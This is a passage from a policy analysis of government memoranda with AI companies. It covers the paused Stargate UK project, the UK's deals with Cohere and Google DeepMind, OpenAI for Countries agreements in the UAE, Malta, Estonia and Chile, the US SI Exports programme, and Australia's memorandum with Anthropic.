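There was no building work in the first quarter of 2026, and on 9 April OpenAI paused the project, saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The regulatory worry was mainly about copyright and AI training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) noted that the company was cutting back its spending plans before an expected stock market listing. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* found no construction at Cobalt Park and no planning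 applications for new data centre capacity there.

On 3 July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) also described the newspaper's earlier findings about Nscale. In March a reporter had gone to Loughton in Essex, where Nscale planned to build a separate supercomputer, and found a working scaffolding yard. The government had also publicised an unsigned £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale. DSIT admitted that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments".

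*英国"星际之门"项目被曝为"空头支票"，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarised the July investigation in more detail. According to the article, unnamed sources told the Guardian that the government had hurriedly asked Nscale and OpenAI to agree on a project at Cobalt Park before Trump's visit because it needed a big announcement. Documents released under FOI law showed no meeting between either company and the local authority, although Nscale said one of its executives had been to the area. The unnamed sources come from a project that has gone wrong, so they have reasons to blame someone else, but their account would explain why OpenAI's wording was so tentative and why nobody seems to have inspected the site.

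As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have restarted Stargate UK. When the Guardian asked in July whether it had visited Cobalt Park, the company repeated its April statement. In October Microsoft confirmed that it had left a different data centre deal with Nscale in Britain, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). A week later, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described investment pledges linked to the US–UK technology deal as abandoned. Some of Nscale's British work continues, including a project with BT and Nvidia for up to 14 megawatts at three existing BT sites, but that is far smaller than the planned Stargate UK.

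The government's policy hasn't changed. In November the growth minister said that data centres would go ahead as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

### Influence without delivery

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own interests. The UK's record with OpenAI could count as evidence against capture. The memorandum led to no trials and no data centre, so it has hardly made the state dependent on OpenAI, and it is difficult to see how it could have led to capture.

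Some of the record fits this view, since OpenAI gained little to suggest that it had captured DSIT. In March 2026, while the memorandum was in force, the government backed away from the copyright exemption for AI training that OpenAI would have preferred, and left the existing restrictions in place for the time being. OpenAI also lost its place in GOV.UK Chat to Claude.

But trials are a poor measure of influence. A company can also shape policy through meetings, briefings and advice on what the technology can do, none of which would have appeared in the answer to Valliance. The memorandum's infrastructure section invites OpenAI to advise on how to carry out government policy, which gives it influence even if nothing is built. The Ministry of Justice contract was also valuable to OpenAI. The lack of results is therefore stronger evidence that the public gained little from the memorandum than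 that OpenAI did.

The opposite view is that pausing an investment is itself a way to apply pressure. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the government, told Computer Weekly that the pause might be a way to press for clearer support and more certainty about policy, though he also thought the costs and the coming stock market listing were real reasons for it. In its statement, OpenAI listed regulation among the conditions for resuming the investment, so the statement has the form of an offer.

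Regulation is the less convincing of the two reasons OpenAI gave. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called it "laughable" because companies face similar copyright problems elsewhere in Europe. Nscale put €695 million into a project in Portugal, where the EU's AI Act applies, while Britain has no general AI law. Stargate UK was also meant for running finished models, whereas the copyright dispute is about training them. Rules on training would matter to the site only if OpenAI also planned to train models there, or if ministers extended the rules to models trained abroad.

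Energy is a better explanation. The Next Web put British industrial electricity at roughly four times the price in the United States, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, attributed Microsoft's departure from its own deal with Nscale to waiting for power. Delays are a different problem from high prices, but Microsoft, which had no part in the copyright argument at Cobalt Park, also found electricity a reason to leave.

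OpenAI probably paused for commercial reasons and mentioned regulation because it had nothing to lose by doing so. It had signed nothing that obliged it to build, and it had spent little on a site it had apparently never seen. Ministers had more to lose because their press release said "will" where OpenAI had said only "explore". Any leverage OpenAI gained came mostly from that press release rather than from the memorandum.

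There is little sign that the pressure worked. No published record connects a change in British policy to the pause. Ministers have since been willing to discuss one concession, on the Digital Services Tax, but Washington has demanded it under threat of tariffs. Reynolds's warning about a British AI law concerned access to the newest models, not data centres. That access probably gives OpenAI more leverage than data centres do, and the company can use it without building anything.

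OpenAI remained welcome in Britain after the pause. In October, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the backers of a £100 million British laboratory for AI and biosecurity (Koopman, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*).

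## The United Kingdom with Cohere and Google DeepMind

DSIT drafted its memorandum with Google DeepMind, published in December 2025, much more carefully than the one with Cohere, published that June. Cohere's memorandum ends with two sentences of legal terms, while Google DeepMind's has a whole part on legal terms, covering duration, money, competitions, conflicts of interest and data. Between the two, the government also made an agreement with Google Cloud, which drew much more criticism than either.

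### Cohere and the defence clause

Cohere sells AI mainly to businesses, and much of its memorandum describes similar work for the state. Cohere and DSIT will "explore" AI tools for civil servants, possibly including data analysis in health, and the company may do research with AISI on safeguards. The firmest promise is that Cohere "will" give its latest models and expert support to fellows on two schemes that DSIT was about to launch. AI Pioneer trains researchers from other fields to use AI in their own, and AI Global brings AI researchers from overseas to Britain.

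The section on defence is two sentences long. Cohere and the government will exchange good practice and look for ways to support the use of AI in defence. This might include "informing the development of policy positions".

The text doesn't specify whose positions these are or what they concern. The natural reading is that Cohere's staff could advise officials on military AI policy while it was still being developed, for instance on how to test a model before the armed forces use it. Cohere would have a commercial interest in that policy, since it could later sell to the armed forces under those rules.

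The clause gives Cohere no new legal right, since any company can already write to a minister, answer a consultation or ask for a meeting. But an official who wants to consult Cohere can now point to a published government document that encourages it, and most of Cohere's competitors have nothing similar. Officials need technical advice on military AI, and the companies that build the models are an obvious source. The clause's weakness is that it doesn't require officials to hear from anyone else, or to record and publish what Cohere tells them.

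It would therefore be hard to tell from routine disclosures whether officials have ever used it. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but these describe each meeting's subject in only a few words and leave out most officials. Britain's register of lobbyists covers consultants who lobby for clients, not a company's own staff. An FOI request to the Ministry of Defence and DSIT's successors for Cohere's briefings since June 2025 would be a better test, although the exemptions for defence and for policy still in development could block part of the answer.

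### Canada's agreements with a company it had funded

Canada's lobbying rules make the same kind of contact easier to see. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, is registered to lobby the federal government, including the prime minister's office, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. The subjects listed in his registration include providing expertise to the Canadian AI Safety Institute and discussing Canada's role in global AI leadership.

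Canada signed two memoranda with Cohere in 2025. It announced the first in mid-June, together with the British memorandum, when Gomez met both countries' prime ministers in Ottawa. The first Canadian memorandum covered government services, research with the Canadian institute and Cohere's plans for data centres in Canada. The second, of 19 August, covers the use of AI across the public service and the export of Canadian AI.

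The August memorandum involved no money. A spokesperson for the AI minister told Hemmadi (2025, *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools*) that the government would "explore what's possible", including "potential future testing or evaluation" of Cohere's products. *Ottawa taps Cohere to work on use of AI in public service* (EverythingGP, 2025) noted that the official announcement gave few details of what the company would do.

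Earlier, in March 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) finalised an investment of up to C$240 million in Cohere's C$725 million project to secure computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre. The innovation minister, whose department also leads the Canadian AI Safety Institute, announced the investment. The department was therefore promoting Cohere's growth while leading the body that studies the risks of AI, with Cohere as a research partner.

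Cohere also needed customers. BetaKit put its annualised revenue at about US$100 million and cited a report that this was US$350 million below what the company had forecast to investors in 2023. The government was a very large potential customer, and it had a reason to want Cohere to succeed because it had paid for up to a third of the computing project.

Canadian ministers openly favoured domestic companies. Joël Lightbound, one of the two who signed in August, was responsible for government procurement. In the Government of Canada's announcement, he said he hoped the memorandum would help make the government "a strong market for Canadian AI solutions". DSIT's memorandum with Cohere, by contrast, "does not prejudice future procurement decisions". Canada's wish to depend less on foreign technology is an understandable reason to favour a domestic supplier. But a procurement minister who has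 publicly expressed hope of buying from Canadian companies will find it harder to convince a foreign bidder that a later competition is fair.

### The July 2025 agreement with Google

On 9 July 2025 Peter Kyle announced a partnership with Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and software. According to the UK government's *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of 'ball and chain' legacy*, Google Cloud would help public bodies replace old IT systems and escape restrictive contracts, and would aim to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030. Google DeepMind's experts would advise government engineers.

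Campaigners quoted in the Guardian called the deal "dangerously naive". Some accused ministers of handing public data to an American company, and others complained that nobody could tell what the partnership involved. The Guardian also compared the deal with the government's early work with Palantir, a US data analysis company. That work began in 2020 with services for £1 and led to a £330 million NHS contract in 2023.

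The government told The Stack, a technology news site, that the partnership contained no specific commercial agreement and was not covered by the Procurement Act. Any later contract would have to comply with the Act. In return for its help, Google would get "a visible position in the public sector market", which would bring more choice and competition. Kyle defended the partnership by saying that hundreds of public bodies had been negotiating separately with big technology companies, and that he could get a better price by negotiating for all of them.

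The Stack considered the charge about data unfounded. The government's description supports that view, because a partnership with no commercial agreement would not by itself move any records to Google. The Stack also found that Google had a tiny share of direct government cloud business. Under the G-Cloud 13 purchasing framework, Google Cloud had won £1 million of work, compared with £365 million for Amazon's cloud company. Helping a small competitor is a reasonable way to put pressure on a dominant supplier.

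The Palantir comparison is harder to dismiss. The government itself said Google was giving free help in exchange for visibility to public sector buyers, which companies value because they expect it to lead to sales. The help was also less generous than it sounded, since the training consisted of voluntary online courses tailored from a platform Google already offered for free.

### The terms of the Google DeepMind memorandum

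The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) directly addresses several of these concerns. Taking part is not supposed to help or harm the company "or its affiliates" in any current or future competition. The word "affiliates" matters because Google Cloud does most of the selling to government. The legal signatory is Google LLC in California, although the text calls it Google DeepMind throughout.

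The two sides also state that they do not intend to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in future procurements. This provision comes closer than any other in the British series to naming the problem, but it applies only to purchasing, not to the writing of AI policy, where DSIT's main conflict lay. It also doesn't set up separate teams or any other check.

The memorandum requires compliance with privacy law and a data sharing agreement before the two sides process any personal data between them. It sets no equivalent condition for other data, such as scientific measurements. Under another clause, Google DeepMind helps identify "priorities for AI-ready datasets" in fields such as fusion energy, so the company can advise on which scientific data to prepare first for systems like its own.

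The memorandum lasts 36 months, and its text doesn't require a review during or at the end of that term. DSIT no longer exists, and Demis Hassabis, who signed the memorandum as Google DeepMind's chief executive, moved to a chairman's role in 2026. According to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), staff in London wondered whether Google was shifting power to its Californian headquarters. Because the memorandum has no legal force, its value to Britain depends on whether the company's new leadership still cares about it.

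### A contract awarded to the new partner

The promise about competitions applied immediately, because DSIT was running one for the housing ministry when it published the memorandum. Google Cloud had already entered and later won the contract, which was for an AI tool to help councils decide householder planning applications, such as those for extensions and loft conversions, in about four weeks instead of eight or more.

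Companies could apply from 27 October to 28 November 2025, according to DSIT's tender notice, *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2025). DSIT published the memorandum on 11 December. The invitation to tender, *MHCLG APD Solution* (Hall, 2025), is dated 16 December. DSIT was therefore probably choosing its shortlist while finishing the memorandum.

On 5 February 2026 Google Cloud won the contract, worth £6.9 million before tax, with Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty as associated organisations. The award notice, DSIT's *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2026), lists four losing bidders: AtkinsRéalis, Cognizant, Endava and PA Consulting. All are engineering, IT or consulting firms, not frontier AI companies. "Frontier AI & Technical Capability" had the largest weight in the shortlisting questionnaire, at 40%, which suited a bidder that develops frontier models.

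DSIT took some precautions. It prepared a conflicts assessment, questioned bidders about conflicts of interest, and recorded that its early conversations with the market had given no supplier an unfair advantage. Each bidder also had to build a working prototype in two weeks, unpaid, and demonstrate it. The demonstration was worth 40% of the final score and price 20%. But the notices don't show whether the conflicts assessment covered the memorandum.

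Google had other advantages that probably mattered more. Its Gemini model already powered Extract, a planning tool that i.AI was developing with the same housing ministry. Five final tenders and a live test would have made favouritism difficult, though not impossible, and the memorandum probably made little difference to the result. DSIT could still have avoided the question of favouritism by waiting two months to announce a partnership with one of its bidders.

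Google DeepMind has since blurred the distinction between the partnership and the purchase. *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) presented the planning tool as an example of the company's "National Partnerships for AI" and didn't mention that Google had won a paid contract for it.

### What has followed by late 2026

Councils in Camden, Barnet and Dorset began testing the planning tool in early May 2026. It summarises applications, checks them against local policies and drafts an assessment, which a planning officer then edits and approves or rejects. The UK government's *Building better planning* describes an expansion to ten more planning authorities in 2026 and a wider rollout from 2027, both dependent on good results. Google's *Scaling the UK government's AI vision* calls the results "early and experimental" but describes the company as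 well placed to run the service for more than 300 authorities.

Extract is further along. It turns old planning documents, some of them handwritten, into data that modern software can use, and it has been available to every council in England since 4 June 2026. In December 2025, *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) said Extract would process a document in 40 seconds instead of up to two hours. The government now says it takes two minutes, which is still a large saving. Extract did not result from the memorandum, since civil servants built it and the prime minister announced it six months before Google DeepMind signed.

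"Gemini for Government" was only something for Google to "explore", and the UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth* listed it among things the partnership "could" lead to. *From AI potential to agentic reality* (Costello, 2026), a June review of Google Cloud's British work, doesn't mention a product of that name. It does describe the Department for Transport using Gemini to analyse consultation responses, with a projected saving of £4 million a year, so departments can evidently buy Gemini without a special offer.

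The commitment on schools is a little stronger. Google DeepMind "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum that meets the government's safety expectations. In its own announcement, the company said more cautiously that it was "exploring how to tailor" Gemini to the curriculum. In support, it cited a pilot in Northern Ireland in which teachers saved an average of ten hours a week, and a trial of AI tutoring supervised by teachers. Pupils who received the AI tutoring were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems on later topics than pupils with human tutors alone. The company described the trial as exploratory, and neither study tested a version of Gemini built around England's curriculum.

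Scientists got a firm promise of priority access to Google DeepMind's research tools, but the government and the company had not yet worked out what priority meant. On the day of publication, the government wrote that DSIT and the company would "now work together to determine priority access". Anyone checking whether the promise was kept would need to know which scientists qualify and whom they come ahead of.

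The text also doesn't specify how early AISI gets "priority technical access" to frontier models or whether that access includes unreleased models. Google DeepMind agreed to exchange information with AISI on signs of accelerating AI progress and on emerging security risks, in addition to the joint research described in AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

The automated laboratory was the most prominent project. Google DeepMind said it would set up the lab in Britain in 2026 and that robots there would make and analyse hundreds of new materials a day. One goal is to find better superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. Work on the lab started before the memorandum. The University of Manchester's *Prof. Artem Mischenko* describes a materials scientist who has led the lab's creation at Google DeepMind since November 2025.

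By early December 2026 there appeared to be no announcement that the lab had opened. If it opens late, Google DeepMind will have missed its own target without departing from the memorandum, which doesn't mention this lab. The memorandum commits the two sides only to "work together to support the launch of automated R&D and lab facilities" in Britain, and sets no date.

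## OpenAI for Countries: one company's agreements with many governments

OpenAI's memorandum with Britain is one of a series. The company launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025, about eleven weeks before DSIT published the memorandum. The original plan focused mainly on data centres. Many of the later agreements are cheaper and simpler, and put ChatGPT into schools, ministries and homes.

### What OpenAI offers and what it asks for

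OpenAI (2025) introduced the programme as part of Stargate, its data centre project, and wrote that many countries had asked for "their own Stargates". It offered them:

- help with building data centres in the country, so that the country's data can stay there
- a version of ChatGPT for citizens, adapted to the local language and culture, to improve health care, education and public services
- continued work on the safety and security of its models, including the physical security of data centres
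- a national start-up fund, using local money and some of OpenAI's own.

OpenAI gives up little with the third item, since it has to protect its models wherever they run. The others could be quite valuable to a country with little AI industry of its own.

In return, partner countries "would invest in expanding the global Stargate Project". The launch statement lists "continued US-led AI leadership" among the purposes of this investment, but doesn't give an amount or explain what the investor would receive. A government that accepted these terms would help pay for a data centre at home and others elsewhere. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*, OpenAI and each government would share the cost, on terms adapted to the country. Three weeks after the launch, Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI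 capabilities*, asked whether countries could afford it. Most could not afford anything on Stargate's scale, where a single large site costs tens of billions of dollars.

The stated political aim is to spread "democratic AI". OpenAI gave three examples of what this means: people can choose how they use and direct AI, governments don't use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI.

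None of the three examples requires the partner to be a democracy. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. The launch statement also includes no way to check whether a partner government uses AI to amass control. In practice, "democratic" mostly describes where the technology comes from. OpenAI was more direct about this in a paper on the programme's approach to security, which lists three principles: keeping its technological lead, building an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

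OpenAI promised to run the programme "in coordination with the US government". It had little choice when it came to data centres, because American export controls cover the most advanced AI chips.

In *Open weights and AI for all*, OpenAI later expanded the offer to include open-weight models, which a government can download and run on its own computers. Although OpenAI described this as supporting AI "on US-led rails", these models reduce a country's dependence more than any other part of the offer, because OpenAI can't withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. But OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed.

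### How many countries have joined

OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects with countries or regions. The Chilean newspaper El Mercurio, in an article available as GDA's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026), put the total in November 2026 at eleven countries, including Chile, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Italy, Ireland, Australia and Germany. This is the newspaper's figure, not OpenAI's, and other ways of counting give a higher one.

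OpenAI also runs a related programme, Education for Countries. Digital Watch's *Education for Countries programme signals OpenAI push into public education policy* listed eight initial partners: Estonia, Greece, Italy, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI (2026) added Singapore in May. These nine, the seven countries that El Mercurio named, and Malta make 16 in total, because Italy is on both lists. Argentina would make 17, but OpenAI presented Stargate Argentina as a project with a private company, Sur Energy, which probably explains how Chile could describe itself as the first Latin American country to sign.

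These totals say little about the programme's size, because a one-gigawatt data centre and a three-page memorandum about training each count as one country.

### The United Arab Emirates: investment in both directions

The agreement closest to the launch plan is the first one, which OpenAI announced later in May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due to start running in 2026. The other partners are Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and the Emirati AI company G42. In exchange, the Emirates would invest in Stargate's infrastructure in the United States. Stargate already had Emirati money, because MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had been one of its founding investors in January.

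OpenAI wrote that it had developed the agreement in close coordination with the US government, and thanked President Trump for making it possible. Trump could also have blocked it by refusing licences for the chips. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) described an agreement between the US and Qatari governments that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips to Qatar. A country that wants this kind of data centre needs the agreement of both the company and the US government, and either can later withdraw it.

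It is unclear whether any part of the Abu Dhabi cluster was running by early December 2026. The Emirates have the cheap energy and capital that OpenAI found lacking in Britain when it paused Stargate UK, so the Abu Dhabi project has better prospects.

### Malta and Estonia: access for a whole population

Constantin's report on Chile notes that in May 2026 Malta agreed with OpenAI to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version for individuals. ChatGPT Plus has usually cost $20 a month in the United States, so a year's subscription for 100,000 people would be worth $24 million at that price. A government buying in bulk would expect to pay much less, and OpenAI might accept very little to win users who may later pay for their own subscriptions. The important terms are therefore who pays, how long the offer lasts, and what happens to people's accounts when it ends.

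With an offer like this, the state recommends one company's product to the whole public, which it doesn't do when a ministry buys software for its staff. Competitors then have to sell against something free. The same state also has to enforce consumer and data protection law against that company. Ireland has the leading role on data protection in the European Union because OpenAI has its European base there, and Ireland is also one of the partners El Mercurio named. Ireland's data protection regulator is independent of its ministers, which is some protection, though ministers decide its budget.

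Estonia's agreement covers schools and predates OpenAI for Countries. In February 2025, Estonia and OpenAI announced that secondary pupils would get ChatGPT Edu, starting with the 10th and 11th grades that September. The agreement was part of AI Leap, a national programme that Estonia had designed itself. OpenAI later included Estonia among the first members of Education for Countries. By January 2026, according to Digital Watch, the early rollouts in Estonia and elsewhere involved tens of thousands of students and teachers.

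This figure measures access and doesn't show whether pupils learn more. Education for Countries includes large-scale research on that question, along with national training schemes and certificates. OpenAI is helping to study whether its own product works, so the findings will be much more convincing if Estonian researchers can publish without its approval. OpenAI presented what it called "early learnings" at a conference in London in May and promised to announce another group of countries later in 2026.

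### Abu Dhabi and Chile: AI inside government

Abu Dhabi and Chile both signed agreements with OpenAI about public administration in November 2026, on very different terms. Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate, signed four deals covering permits and investments. It can be a customer, a data centre host and a source of capital for OpenAI at once. Chile signed one non-binding memorandum that involves no money.

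Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, and OpenAI's Sam Altman signed the agreement in San Francisco on 16 November, and OpenAI announced it the next day. The three-page text is meant to help Chile rethink how its government works and delivers services, through "safe and responsible" adoption of AI. Lincolao told El Mercurio that the foreign ministry had reviewed and authorised the agreement.

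According to GDA, the two sides will explore using ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT Edu, the coding agent Codex, advanced models, and tools for cybersecurity and health. OpenAI will also help train civil servants and support start-ups, possibly with technical advice and mentoring. The memorandum mentions opportunities in health, education, research and economic development, so its scope is much wider than the science ministry's own work.

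A joint team will later set goals and write a first work plan. Unlike the May 2025 offer, the agreement gives Chile no data centre and no promise of a start-up fund, and it does not require Chile to invest in Stargate.

The memorandum's most concrete provision is for monthly working meetings between OpenAI's representatives and the ministry. El Mercurio described the agreement as the company's way into the Chilean state. El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios y abre puerta a servicios* (2026) reports that the first stage will be free, but public bodies will have to pay if they decide to develop specific projects. Lincolao has maintained that any commercial relationship would go through a tender.

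A tender would be a real protection, but OpenAI would enter it with large advantages. By then it might have trained officials on its products and spent months discussing what they need. Anthropic may have had a similar head start with Britain's GOV.UK assistant. In Chile, meetings with OpenAI are part of the agreement, and the ministry could reduce the company's advantage by holding the same meetings with other suppliers and publishing the minutes. El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026) reported that the agreement provides for confidentiality, which may make publishing them difficult.

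### The Chilean argument over data and legal powers

Personal data quickly became the main political issue. Gael Yeomans, a deputy and leader of the left-wing Frente Amplio party, accused the minister of signing behind Chile's back without explaining how the state would protect people's data. Lincolao replied in a letter to El Mercurio, quoted in CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global*, that adopting AI "cannot mean handing over Chileans' data".

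The memorandum partly supports the minister. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) confirmed that it doesn't authorise OpenAI to enter state databases. But it leaves the rules on data to future contracts, so Yeomans's question has no answer yet. Narayan gave the British parliament much the same assurance about OpenAI in 2025, with the same gap. Claudia López, a researcher who spoke to Cooperativa, said later contracts could gradually concentrate citizens' information in a single supplier, which she saw as a more realistic danger than an immediate transfer of records.

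Another dispute is over whether Lincolao had the power to sign. Jaime Araya, an opposition deputy, asked the comptroller general, who checks the legality of government decisions in Chile, to look into this. He also objected to the confidentiality clauses, arguing that transparency matters most when a public body deals directly with a multinational company without a procurement process first. 24 Horas' *Contraloría oficia a Lincolao por acuerdo con OpenAI y pide antecedentes* reported that the comptroller's office, in a letter dated 18 November, gave the ministry ten working days to send details of the agreement. The deadline fell in early December, and no reply from the ministry appears to be public yet.

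None of the British memoranda seems to have prompted a comparable legal review. If the comptroller decides that a minister needs specific authority to sign such an agreement, that decision could affect other Chilean ministries that want to do the same, even though the memorandum itself has no legal force.

Chile may also struggle to use its memorandum. The text leaves every goal for later, so it depends heavily on the officials who will set those goals, and the science ministry is losing senior people. On 19 November President José Antonio Kast accepted the resignation of the ministry's undersecretary, Carolina Rossi, after weeks of disagreement with Lincolao over the dismissal of staff. Rossi's predecessor had left in May, also because of differences with the minister. The government's spokesman admitted that the ministry had not worked as expected.

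### The American export programme

OpenAI wrote that its partnership with Chile had the backing of the US Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program, of which OpenAI is an "anchor partner". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's new term for AI.

Trump ordered the programme in July 2025 to sell other countries complete packages of American technology, from chips and data centres to models and applications, so that they don't buy from China. Companies form consortia to put the packages together. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department chose the first 33 in November 2026, and that they will get priority when officials review their exports. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with specific sales abroad where they had identified demand, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).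 The department is setting up a centre as the main national gateway for these exports, described in the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). Washington has also pushed for federal financing.

The programme has probably given Chile little so far. Applications for specific sales opened two weeks after Lincolao signed, so the American support in November was most likely an endorsement rather than money or a licence. Priority in export reviews matters mainly for chips, and Chile's memorandum doesn't involve any. It could become valuable if Chile later wants a large data centre.

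The endorsement does change Chile's position. If the memorandum involved only OpenAI, Chile could let it lapse or choose a competitor with almost no diplomatic consequences. Because the Commerce Department backs it, either decision could come up in trade talks. There is no evidence that Washington has pressured Chile over the agreement, but it has linked trade to technology policy elsewhere by threatening Britain with tariffs over the Digital Services Tax.

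Chile has such policy decisions to make. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, in a briefing for American exporters, drew attention to a Chilean bill to regulate AI and a December 2026 deadline for complying with new data protection rules. The science ministry, which presented the bill under the previous government, is now also OpenAI's partner. This puts the ministry in much the same position as DSIT in Britain, except that a foreign government also wants the partnership to succeed.

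The Commerce Department also has a conflict of interest. It promotes American AI abroad, licenses chip exports, and contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. A foreign government that relies on CAISI's judgement of a model would be relying on the same department that is helping to sell the model.

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the US administration should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, not simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The Chilean memorandum looks like one of those deals, since OpenAI had been signing similar agreements for well over a year. Following this advice would make the programme more useful to the United States, but it would also give a country like Chile more reason to ask what Washington expects in return.

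### Access, dependence and bargaining power

The best argument for the programme is that a country can gain from AI without building it. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI for Countries, made this case in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (January 2026). By "capability overhang" he meant the gap between those who make full use of today's AI and everyone else. He warned that a few countries could pull further ahead while others fall behind in ways that would be hard to reverse. The accompanying report, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), pointed out that the largest economic gains from earlier technologies, such as steam engines and semiconductors, came from putting them to everyday use on a large scale.

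The history is sound, and few states can afford to train a frontier model. But the argument supports using AI in general, and Osborne's job is to persuade governments to use OpenAI's. Chile is also a poor fit for the description of a country falling behind. It had the highest score in the 2025 Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, and the American export briefing cited an estimate that 78% of Chilean companies were already using or exploring AI, which they could do without a memorandum.

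The case is stronger for the civil service, which tends to adopt technology more slowly. Patricio Cofré, who leads data and AI work at the consultancy EY, told El Mercurio that training officials and modernising services was the most important part of the agreement, because it could simplify procedures for the public. He added that it would need clear rules on data and measurable results, neither of which exists yet. Eduardo Cretton, a conservative deputy, suggested that some critics would like the state to remain as slow as a pedal-powered tank.

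Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who holds Chile's national prize for applied sciences, criticised the agreement, asking whether the country wanted to depend on "a company with so little ethics". California's attorney general had sued OpenAI over alleged safety failings on the day Lincolao signed. Lincolao denied that the agreement meant relying on other people's technology. She said Chile was working with several partners to build its own abilities, and cited an agreement with the voice company ElevenLabs that would give 185 Chilean start-ups access to its tools.

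In February 2026 Chile's previous government launched Latam-GPT, an open model that universities, libraries and foundations across Latin America helped build. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* reported that Aldo Valle, then science minister, said the region "cannot simply be a passive user or recipient" of AI systems. He was worried about the loss of local traditions. Latam-GPT is unlikely to match OpenAI's best models at most tasks, but officials could use it where local knowledge or control over the software matters more than ability. Chile can support Latam-GPT and work with OpenAI, provided that the free first stage with OpenAI doesn't draw money and staff away from the regional model.

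OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that people increasingly see AI as critical national infrastructure, comparable to electricity. Governments regulate electricity companies closely, often including their prices, and require them to keep the supply running. OpenAI's memorandum with Chile contains no such duties. If AI becomes as important as electricity, Chile will need enforceable terms on price, continuity of service and the right to switch suppliers.

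Countries differ greatly in their power to get such terms. The Emirates can offer capital and energy, and Britain has a testing institute whose work the companies find useful. Chile and Malta have less to trade, and OpenAI could lose either as a customer without much harm. Their main leverage is that they can choose another supplier, and it is strongest before officials have built their daily work around one company's products. Chile is still at that stage, so the contracts that follow, and the order in which the ministry negotiates them, will matter more than the memorandum Lincolao signed.

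## Australia and Anthropic: what released documents show about the negotiation

Governments usually publish a memorandum and keep the negotiations private, but Australia has released some records of its negotiations with Anthropic. Its industry department, Treasury and the prime minister's department released emails and briefings under freedom of information law. These show that Anthropic edited the text, officials proposed additions, and the two sides discussed a draft policy on data centres about three weeks before Anthropic endorsed the policy in the memorandum.

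### The text of 1 April 2026

Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, signed the memorandum with Dario Amodei in Canberra on 1 April 2026. The Australian Government presented it as a way to advance the National AI Plan, its strategy of December 2025. The memorandum covers:

- technical exchanges on AI's capabilities and risks with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute
- the use of Anthropic's Economic Index to study AI's effects on natural resources, farming, health care and finance
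- energy supply and data centres, including forecasts of what frontier AI will need in Australia and the region
- support for start-ups, researchers and training
- work with the public service to train staff, find uses for AI and ensure that Anthropic's models "reflect democratic values".

Most of the memorandum is exploratory. Its clearest promise is that Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers, a policy published nine days earlier.

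*Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (GovTech Review, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would share its findings on emerging risks and take part in joint evaluations, but the signed version of the MOU mentions neither.

The memorandum has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in government purchasing, grants or "regulatory decisions". It also leaves the government free to deal with other companies.

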